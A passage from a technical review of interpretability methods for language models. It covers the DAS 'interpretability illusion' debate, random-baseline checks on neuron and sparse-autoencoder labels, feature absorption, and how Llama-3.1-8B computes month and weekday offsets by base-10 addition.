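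This suggested a reason for the finding by Hase and colleagues that ROME's edits succeed regardless of where causal tracing locates the fact. If x is the activity of the MLP's neurons and W the matrix that converts it into the layer's output, a rank-one edit adds

(bᵀx) a

to that output, where a is what the edit writes and b determines which inputs trigger it. Now suppose that the weights stay fixed and an experimenter replaces x with x − (vᵀx)v, where v can have any length. This adds

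−(vᵀx) Wv

which has the same form. To imitate the edit, Wv must point along a, and vᵀx must vary in step with bᵀx. The first requirement fixes only the part of v that W reads. The disconnected part is free, so the experimenter can choose it to meet the second requirement.

In layers 20 to 35 of the model's 48, this imitation was very similar to the ROME edit by every measure that Makelov and colleagues used. Without the disconnected part, its rewrite score was always below 0.001. An edit can therefore detect the subject from activity that normally doesn't affect the layer's output, and write the new answer along a normally dormant direction. This can work even if the old fact isn't stored in these layers, though the result doesn't show that they store nothing. Makelov and colleagues don't object to such edits, because an edit is meant to change the model.

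### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to the word "illusion" and to the test behind it. They applied the test to the direction that everyone accepts in the three-unit network, the third unit. It too has a part that the output weights ignore:

(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

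The first part has no effect on the output, because 2·(−0.4) + 1·0.8 = 0. Patching with only the second part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the accepted direction keeps just 20% of its effect and fails the test. Wu and colleagues argue that this will be common, because the directions along which inputs make activations vary need not be the ones that affect the next layer.

The 20% depends on using the second part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues had described patching the subspace that this part spans, which means rescaling the part to length one. This raises the accepted direction's output from 1.8 to 5, whereas Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make that direction look worse. Their conclusion still holds, because the disputed direction also gives 5 when rescaled, and it gives a better output than the accepted direction, 2.6, when neither is rescaled. The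 test therefore can't identify the right direction in this network, with or without rescaling. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output weights read 768 dimensions instead of one.

Their second objection is that the effect is small. In the disputed MLP layer, patching flipped between 0% and 4.2% of the answers, although GPT-2 solves 91.6% of the prompts. DAS reached around 85% in their own study of Alpaca-7B, and they would have treated 4% as a failure to find anything. They add that the logit measure can exaggerate an effect, since a fall in the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as removing about half the logit difference. That extreme case isn't representative here, because GPT-2's average logit difference of 3.5 corresponds to odds of 33 to 1 for the right name, and halving it would reduce them to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that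 three components with such an effect would together flip the answer. Still, this direction would not have misled a researcher who judged DAS by accuracy.

The factual-recall experiment has a more basic weakness, which is that Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so the direction only had to turn one particular answer into another. Wu and colleagues say that DAS, like any other trained model, needs many training examples and separate test examples. In the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) add that the effect seems strongest when the method overfits a small dataset. That version has a new co-author, Atticus Geiger, who was first author of the original DAS paper and co-wrote the reply.

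When Wu and colleagues reran the indirect-object experiment, they got 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP, much as Makelov and colleagues had. The two groups disagree mainly about what such a result means. Wu and colleagues point out that the three-unit network can be described as computing x − x + x, which copies the input in two different ways. On this view, patching the disputed direction reveals a real copy that another copy normally cancels. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the hidden units' coordinates would make the disputed direction look like the natural one. They reply that in a transformer such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, and that attention heads and MLP layers appear to do different jobs.

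### States that the model never reaches

Patching can activate unused parts of a network in other ways. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that DAS, patching with the difference between two class averages, and replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction all produced activations outside the model's usual distribution. They illustrate how this can happen with a network whose activations fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc.

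A departure of this kind is harmless if later layers ignore it. Grant and colleagues built a small network to show when it is not. One of its units fires only if h₁ + h₂ is greater than h₃ + h₄. This never happens on the natural states:

- **Class A:** (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- **Class B:** (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

Adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first class B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit now fires, and it alone makes the network answer "A". The patch has the predicted effect, but through a unit that no natural input activates. Whether such a departure from natural activations is harmful depends on the claim being made, and it would not matter to someone who only wanted to control the output.

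As a partial remedy, they add a penalty to DAS that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. When they repeated the Alpaca experiment, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. They say the penalty reduces the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested whether closeness to natural activations is a good safeguard. Liu and Chen planted extra pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to see which patches had relied on them. One task was to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". When they trained DAS on the altered models, three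 of the four kinds of pathway gave similar results, with 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on this task coming mainly through the planted pathways. DAS relied much less on the fourth kind, in which every neuron stayed within its usual range.

Distance from natural activations did worse than chance at spotting these cases, with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46 on the pronoun task. Patches that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. A penalty on unusual activity in later layers worked better. In GPT-2, it cut the share of DAS successes that relied on the planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5% for the same three kinds.

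DAS can exploit planted pathways, but that doesn't show that ordinary models contain them. To look for natural cases, Liu and Chen held later neurons within their usual ranges and measured how much of each patch's effect disappeared. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful patches by standard methods relied heavily on neurons outside those ranges. They found possible exceptions in Qwen2.5-7B after barring DAS from the main direction of variation and the direction it had first learned. On a grammar task, 49 of its 154 remaining successes relied on such neurons. The low rates for standard methods are only partly reassuring, because the same check caught at most 2.6% of the cases in which patches had used the fourth kind of planted pathway. It also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it can't detect a pathway that runs through attention.

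### Comparing a part with the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) examined a puzzle in published results. Patching a direction learned by DAS often changes the output more than patching the whole activation, even though the whole activation includes that direction. Researchers often take a larger effect as a sign that the method has isolated the concept more cleanly.

Let Δ be the difference between the source and target activations, and let w be the gradient of the output score with respect to the activation. The score is the logit of the source prompt's answer minus that of the target prompt's answer. To first order, which means ignoring curvature, patching along a direction d changes the score by

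(wᵀd)(dᵀΔ)

If the activation is split into perpendicular directions, these effects add up to wᵀΔ, the effect of patching the whole activation. One part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together change the output in the opposite direction. The sum is exact in the three-unit network because that network is linear. With inputs 1 and 5, the disputed direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 contributes +4, the perpendicular direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 contributes −4, and the third unit contributes +4. The total is 4, the difference between the two inputs. The same sum appears in the reply as x − x + x.

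The largest effect that any single direction can have is

½(wᵀΔ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖)

which in this network is 8.3. The best direction would therefore raise the output from 1 to 9.3, although the source input would give only 5. A training objective that keeps rewarding a larger effect will favour such a direction. Standard DAS has an objective close to this, because it raises the probability of the desired answer for as long as it can. If w and Δ are perpendicular, patching the whole activation does nothing, but the best single direction still has an effect. This is the dormant-pathway case in another form. The excess doesn't require the unrestricted alignment maps that can match any network to any algorithm, since a single direction is enough.

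To measure how much the training objective matters, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS on 90 tasks in fourteen models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began at the last activation before the output, where patching the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the prompt. With the standard objective, DAS had a median effect 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the prompt, starting from the same initial directions, the median result was 3.0% away from that target.

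Earlier in the network, in the six smallest models, standard DAS had a larger effect than whole-activation patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. For the film review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it," patching the whole activation at "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B shifted the verdict 9% as much as changing the full review did, while patching only the DAS direction there shifted it 86% as much. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention patterns at their original values, the DAS effect also fell to 9%. Patching the learned direction had evidently made later heads attend more to that word. Across all locations, holding attention fixed removed 58% of the amount by which DAS exceeded whole-activation patching. Liu and Chen's check doesn't cover attention, so their low rates in unmodified models are compatible with this result.

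At 4,300 locations, patching a direction learned by DAS had an effect, but patching the whole activation, alone or in combination with one other part of the sentence, had no significant effect. The DAS effects were mostly small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the prompt.

Changing the objective again removed most of the excess, but only when the target was the effect of patching the whole activation at the same location. That result is almost true by construction, since a method trained to hit a target usually hits it. DAS still overshot when its target was the effect of replacing the whole prompt, because one location normally supplies only part of that effect. The experiment shows that the size of a learned effect reflects the target the researcher chose. It doesn't offer a better way to locate a concept, because the researcher has to measure the whole-activation effect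 first.

The same comparison changes how some published scores look. On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods for locating concepts, the median DAS score is two to three times that of patching the whole activation. But when the benchmark subtracts performance on arbitrary labels, much as Hewitt and Liang did for probes, DAS beats whole-activation patching on the median task at only two of nine model sizes. A published sentiment direction scored 109.8% in Pythia-1.4B, where patching the whole layer scores exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code and got 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the excess over 100% may be noise.

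They recommend a check for any learned effect:

1. Patch the whole activation at the same place, alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and measure the larger effect.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of it, and attribute any excess to the training objective.
3. If patching the whole has no clear effect, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the model uses that place.

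In each case, they also suggest repeating the learned patch with attention held fixed. This check requires no further training and at most five model runs per pair of test prompts.

In the indirect-object results, the check counts against the MLP direction, because patching it removed 46.7% of the logit difference while patching the whole MLP removed −8%. But the direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted also removed more than its whole component did, 140.7% against 123.6% for the residual stream. A larger effect therefore doesn't show that a direction is wrong, and the case for the accepted one rests on its similarity to what the name movers read. The check also doesn't settle whether the MLP contains two real signals that cancel, since patching the whole layer measures only their sum. It does show that, on these prompts, the layer as a whole doesn't pass the position on to the output,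 which is what someone tracing the circuit needs to know.

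## Feature labels and random baselines, from 2021

A researcher who uses DAS decides in advance what the learned direction should mean, but other researchers start with a neuron or direction whose meaning they don't know. They usually label it by running the network on many inputs, finding those that activate the neuron or direction most strongly, and describing what those inputs have in common. Olah and colleagues also ran other tests before they called a neuron a curve detector, but researchers studying language models have often relied mainly on the inputs that produced the strongest activations.

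### One neuron, several meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the 768 neurons in BERT's last layer at a special token that stands for the whole sentence. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, the top sentences opened with a date and reported an event. Among sentences from novels, they described a character taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each list by itself suggests a clear label for the neuron.

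To measure how often this happens, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen.

| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The strongest examples did have more in common with each other than random sentences did. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern is no evidence that a neuron has a special role. The annotated neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections.

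Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the geometry of BERT's embedding space. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each collection occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours that share a topic, and the topic changes with the collection. Annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns, since one reported almost three times as many per set as another.

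They did find some directions with a stable meaning. For about 1.6% of pairs of a neuron and a common word, far more than chance would produce, the word became steadily more frequent as the neuron's activation increased in all four collections, or steadily less frequent in all four. They advised checking a label on several datasets.

### Checking the label on new text

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* automated the labeling of neurons. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of a neuron from its activations on some text, then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations. Each explanation's score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. It acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8.

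In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of these high-scoring explanations. An explanation such as "days of the week" implies that the neuron fires on every day of the week and on nothing else. To test whether the neuron fired on everything the explanation covered, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing matching words. To test whether it fired on anything else, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and checked whether that text matched the explanation. The "days of the week" neuron did not fire on a sentence about Thursday but did fire on one about Philadelphia.

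On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the matching inputs, and only 50% of the inputs they fired on were matches. The explanations did carry information. Their F1 score, which combines the two percentages, was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for explanations paired with random neurons. But F1 barely correlated with OpenAI's score (−0.1). This may be partly because all 300 explanations had similar OpenAI scores.

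Huang and colleagues also show how a bad explanation can score well. OpenAI computed the score on ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score can reflect the error only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance of that is about 0.5%. A test that samples both years equally would reveal the error, because the neuron would fire on only half the inputs that match the explanation.

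Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model used the neurons as the explanations suggested. For "years", they ran prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and patched in activations from a prompt with another year. On most tasks, patching the neurons whose explanations best fitted the concept changed the answer about as often as patching random neurons. Patching neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the relevant words worked much better. This counts against using the explanations to decide what to edit. OpenAI had said its explanations covered only what activates a neuron and not its effects, so the result doesn't refute its claim. Huang's team also found no task on which patching a single neuron changed the model's behaviour, which suggests that neurons may be the wrong thing to label.

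### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

If a network stores its features in superposition, most neurons will respond to several of them and no short label will fit. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features. It reads an activation x, converts it into a much longer list of numbers f, and tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each entry of f belongs to one latent, the SAE's candidate for a feature. The encoder (W_enc and b_enc) determines when a latent is active, and the function σ sets most entries to zero. The decoder matrix W_dec gives each latent a direction, and the rebuilt activation x̂ is a sum of the active latents' directions plus a constant. Training on activations from a large body of text minimises

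‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

where S(f) is a penalty that grows with the activity of the latents, and λ sets its weight. Some versions instead keep only the k largest entries. For a layer of Gemma 2 2B whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, an SAE might have 73,728 latents, with about 160 active at a time.

The training needs no labels. Researchers name the latents afterwards, based on the text that activates them. Usually one language model writes a description of the latent, and another uses that description to predict where the latent will be active. OpenAI used essentially the same procedure for neurons.

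Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2023 that the latents of a sparse autoencoder trained on a small transformer were much easier to interpret than the transformer's neurons. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) attributes to the 2023 work the conjecture that a large enough dictionary might contain the network's "true features".

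### The same scores from an untrained network

In 2018, the same year Zhang and Bowman trained probes on random representations, Adebayo and colleagues published a similar check on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect a network's prediction. They randomised the network's weights, and the maps still looked plausible. A map that looks the same without the training can't be evidence of what the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recounts this result and builds a general statistical argument on such cases.

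Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same check to SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several copies with random weights. Some copies were the models before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, either in every layer or in all except those that convert tokens to vectors and back. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation.

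For each SAE, they sampled 100 latents and had a language model describe them. In another prompt, they presented text with certain tokens marked and asked whether the marks fitted the description. In the largest model they tested, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was near chance. In smaller models, the random networks scored somewhat lower. The result for smaller models agrees with Bricken and colleagues, who ran this comparison on a one-layer transformer in 2023 and found that the scores separated trained from random networks.

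A random network can pass because it still gives each word a consistent representation, and words are already sparse and meaningful. One latent from an untrained model fired on "trainers" and another on "papers". The written label can hide how simple such a latent is. In a network with entirely random weights, one latent's three strongest examples contained "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". All three include "Stark", but the label described nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

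Heap and colleagues expected trained networks to have more abstract features, so they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained model but stayed low in the random ones, where latents that fired on many different tokens tended to have poor labels. Only the trained model had latents of this kind that matched their descriptions well. The average score doesn't show this difference because a latent that detects one word is easy to describe.

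### Exceptions that a label hides

Even in a trained network, a latent can fit its label on almost every example and still miss cases systematically. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent that appears to detect words starting with S in Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Gemma 2. It classifies words with an F1 of 0.81 but does not activate on "short", although the model can spell that word and a linear probe on the same activations detects the S.

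A second latent fires on "short" instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the S direction as the main latent normally does. Ablating it affected the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than ablating any other latent did. To test whether this effect came from the S component, Chanin and colleagues removed only that component from the latent. Ablating the latent then no longer had a significant effect.

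They call this feature absorption and attribute it to the sparsity penalty. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and h the direction for everything else about "short", where s and h are orthogonal unit vectors. An SAE could represent the word with two latents, each with an activation of 1, or with a single latent that points along s + h and has an activation of √2. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second option uses fewer latents, and if the penalty is the sum of the activations, it falls from 2 to 1.41. The main S latent must then be inactive on "short", because otherwise s would be counted twice.

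An experiment with four artificial features confirmed the explanation. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only in the presence of another, more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one.

Looking at the strongest examples can't reveal this kind of error, since the latent is active in all of them. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every one of the several hundred SAEs they tested on language models, and it was more common in larger and sparser ones. Their measure depends on thresholds chosen by inspection, and it probably undercounts absorption because it requires a single latent to take over completely. Most of the evidence is also about spelling, and *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses the first-letter task to measure absorption, so it is less clear how often a latent for a concept such as deception has similar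 gaps.

### Several dictionaries for the same layer

The sparsity penalty also affects which features a dictionary contains. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one for the blue square. The larger SAE's activations are sparser, although the network represents colour and shape separately.

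To find out whether this happens in practice, they trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of these latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Others made it worse because they duplicated latents already there. Replacing the duplicated latents with their counterparts from the larger SAE generally improved the reconstruction again.

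They also trained SAEs on the directions of another SAE's latents. A latent for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". These parts resembled latents in smaller SAEs, which supports the view that the larger SAE had combined them. The decomposition alone would be weak evidence, because an SAE is designed to find such parts.

These results are evidence against the idea that a single dictionary can list a network's basic features. A coarse and a fine description of the same activation can both be accurate, so the results don't show that the Einstein latent is false. Leask and colleagues suggest trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

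Dictionaries can differ even at the same size. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that training an SAE twice on the same data and model may produce different concepts, though other work has found the dictionaries fairly stable in some settings. The text used to identify a feature also matters. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a feature for refusing requests that was identified on chat-formatted text but did not carry over when the same model processed web pages.

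### Frozen dictionaries

Two publications from 2025 cast doubt on whether SAEs are the best tool for a job, which is a separate question from whether an SAE is only one of many possible dictionaries. AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, reported that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results on practical tasks and gave SAE research a lower priority. Chanin and colleagues had already found, on a small scale, that no SAE latent matched a linear probe at detecting first letters. Such comparisons measure usefulness. A probe is trained on labelled examples of the concept, so it can outperform an SAE even if the SAE's latents are real features.

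Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs find real features. They built 100-dimensional artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore rebuild activations fairly well without finding most of the features that produced them. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, so features in real networks may be easier or harder to find.

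Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so for Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they had fixed some parts at random values:

- **Frozen decoder.** The latents' directions stay random, and training adjusts only when each latent fires.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
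- **Frozen encoder.** The pattern of inputs to which each latent responds stays random. Training adjusts its threshold and its direction.

They scored each version on standard tests. In one, they trained a classifier on a single latent to detect a concept, such as a person's profession. In another, they edited facts by moving latent values from one word to another. After an edit from "Tokyo" to "Paris", for example, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The editing score averages success at changing the intended fact and at preserving the others. The table shows results for one type of SAE, BatchTopK, at layer 12.

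| Version | Variance explained | Concept detection, one latent | Fact editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Labels for the soft-frozen version were also nearly as accurate as those for the fully trained one (0.88 against 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, and that passing the standard tests doesn't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

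The second conclusion is better supported than the first. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every test, and the headline comparison uses whichever baseline did best on each one. Across all the models and layers, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons and did significantly better in 41 of the 60 comparisons on concept detection and fact editing. Each comparison used only three training runs, so the other 19 are weak evidence that the baselines perform as well as the trained SAEs.

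An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5 on the editing test, because it preserves every other fact but fails to change the intended one. One frozen version on Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and detected concepts at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. The frozen decoder's 0.554 in the table is therefore not much better than the score expected from changing nothing.

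Only the soft-frozen decoder, then, matches the trained SAE at editing, and its directions are not very random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 along any direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random starting point would almost never have a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more with a given feature, but a latent could still learn to point substantially towards one. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a perpendicular component of 0.31. The editing score fell only to 0.681, and concept detection to 0.637, so good scores don't require large changes of direction.

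In both decoder baselines, training can also freely adjust when each latent fires. Labels describe when a latent fires, so many of these latents are, unsurprisingly, easy to label. The frozen encoder is the harder test of labelling, and about 30% of its latents had labels with an accuracy above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5. These latents still take their input from a trained model's activations, and Bolukbasi and colleagues had already found that random directions in such activations produce convincing patterns.

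### What a match with chance refutes

Neither team treats its result as a refutation of SAEs. Heap and colleagues write that theirs does not imply that SAEs fail to find meaningful features in trained models, and Korznikov and colleagues describe theirs as a criticism of evaluation methods. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks left probes in the same position. If a score is equally high without training, it can't support the claim that training produced the feature, but the feature may still exist.

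For some latents, the random network does undermine the claim that they reflect something the model learned. A latent that fires on "papers" in an untrained model detects that word, so a similar latent in a trained model needn't be a result of training. Latents that fire on many different tokens and still fit their labels are better candidates for learned features, because Heap and colleagues found them only in the trained model. They also cite a study of chess-playing transformers in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language is a harder case because words are sparse and meaningful before any network processes them.

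SAEs have had practical successes too. Leask and colleagues note that researchers have used them to recover the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2. Lee and colleagues cite Sieve, a set of SAEs for code. Intervening on its features for regular expressions, a notation for searching text, improved a model's performance on relevant problems. These results support particular features on particular tasks, and a frozen SAE would be a useful control.

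The strongest evidence for a single latent's role comes from testing abilities that a random network lacks. Chanin and colleagues showed that the model relied on the S component of the "short" latent to name the word's first letter. An untrained network can't name first letters, so ablating one of its latents couldn't damage that ability. The same experiment also exposed a gap in another latent's label.

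## How Llama adds months and weekdays, 2024 to 2026

An SAE gives each latent a single direction, which suits a property that varies in degree. It suits days of the week less well, because they form a cycle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension and found that several language models arrange days and months in circles. The natural explanation of how such a model computes "six months after August" is that it rotates around the circle, as researchers had proposed for small networks trained on modular addition. In 2026 another team tested this explanation against ordinary addition in an experiment where the two predict different numbers.

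### Circles of days and months

Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In GPT-2 small, they found circles for the days, the months and the years of the 20th century, each in order. In Mistral 7B, they found circles for days and months. Mistral's activation for "very early on Monday" was closer to Sunday than its activation for "very late on Monday", so the circle seems to represent time continuously.

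To find out whether models use these circles, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Four months from January is". They trained a linear probe to map the activation at the month's token to the point

(cos 2πα/12, sin 2πα/12)

where α is the number of the month. They then moved the activation to another month's point and set everything else in it to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. The same was true of days, with 7 in place of 12.

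They concluded that the circles are "the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks", but were more cautious about how the models add. In an appendix, they suggest that the models may use something like the Clock or Pizza algorithm, because when they subtracted the contributions of the two inputs, the answers also formed a circle at the last token of the prompt.

The interventions changed only which day or month the model started from. A model that reads August off the circle as the number 8, then adds 6 by ordinary addition, would respond to them in the same way. Two of the results were already reasons for caution, since GPT-2 small had the circles but answered only 10 of 144 month questions correctly, and the two larger models failed on explicit modular sums such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

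### Fourteen or two

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested the closest rival explanation in Llama-3.1-8B. To find the month six months after August, the model could rotate six steps around a circle of twelve and arrive directly at February, or it could use base-10 addition, computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. Both methods give the same answer, but only addition produces a 14 that is distinct from 2, because the two numbers are the same point on a circle of twelve.

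They first used DAS to find where the model combines its inputs. Just before the MLP in layer 18, at the last token, they could change the starting month or the number of months separately. Just after it, they could change the answer, but their success rate at changing the starting month alone was about 80 percentage points lower. The answer to a plain sum such as "6+8=" appeared at the same place.

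They then ran the model on "What month is six months after August?" and patched the resulting activation into the model's run on an unrelated sum, but only in the subspaces that DAS had linked to the answers of the two tasks. If the activation records only February's position, the model should answer 2 or fail to give a sensible number. If it records the base-10 sum of 8 plus 6, the model should answer 14.

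At layer 18, the model gave the sum predicted by base-10 addition in over 60% of cases, if answers exactly 100 too high (such as 114 instead of 14) count as matches. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the extra hundreds appear because calendar sums are too small to need a hundreds digit. Questions with the same answer but different sums also produced different numbers. For example, sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, and a circle of twelve would place them at the same point.

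The reverse patch worked too. Copying the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months should make the model answer "February". Such patches gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours of the day. For months, the success rate was about the same as the model's normal accuracy.

The first patch could also produce 14 if the activation carried 6 and 8 separately and later layers in the plain sum added them. The DAS results are evidence against this, because after layer 18 the starting month was no longer easy to change separately.

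The patch also helps explain the model's mistakes. For month questions that the model answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", the patch still produced the right sum (here 30) in 63% of cases. In these cases the model had apparently added correctly but then failed to convert the sum to the right month (here June).

The model answered every question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% when it was higher and the answer fell in the next year. Rotation would not explain this gap. The gap is weaker evidence than the patch, however, because Llama 3 8B had correctly answered 143 of the 144 month questions that Engels and colleagues asked, and more than half of those crossed the end of the year. They had worded the questions differently, added smaller numbers of months and counted only month names as possible answers, so the difficulty may depend on the test.

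### Circles with other periods

Feucht and colleagues also looked for the original circles. They found these circles at the token for the starting day or month, in layers throughout the model. They couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, although they could already change the answer by patching after layer 18. Not finding a circle earlier isn't conclusive by itself, because their probe searched only the five directions of greatest variation, and Engels and colleagues had found a circle of answers in Mistral only after subtracting the inputs' contributions.

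The layer-18 activations did contain other circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On a circle of period 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 fall on the same point, which helps find the last digit of a sum but not count months. The probes used to find these circles had been trained only on plain sums, so finding the same pattern in calendar questions is good evidence that Llama represents numbers the same way in both tasks.

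Moving the activation along these circles also changed the answers. For "four months after March", where the sum is 7, moving it to the position for 6 should make the model answer "June". This worked on average, but only after Feucht and colleagues enlarged the circles to ten times their normal size. Results also varied between prompts, and steering largely failed for "three months after January". At normal strength, these directions don't seem to determine the answer by themselves.

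### Twenty-eight neurons

The MLP in layer 18 uses a small set of neurons for all four tasks. Feucht and colleagues selected 28 neurons whose output weights lay largely within the subspace that DAS had found for the answers to plain sums. Using the same criterion, they selected 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one of these neurons were among the 28, even though DAS had been trained separately on each task. The table gives accuracy with offsets of up to one full cycle.

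| Task | Intact model (%) | Only the 28 neurons left in this MLP (%) | The 28 neurons set to zero (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 |
| Months | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 |

The 28 neurons make up 0.2% of this MLP, but removing them reduced accuracy far more than removing all the others. Accuracy without them was still well above chance, which is about 8% for months and 4% for hours, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

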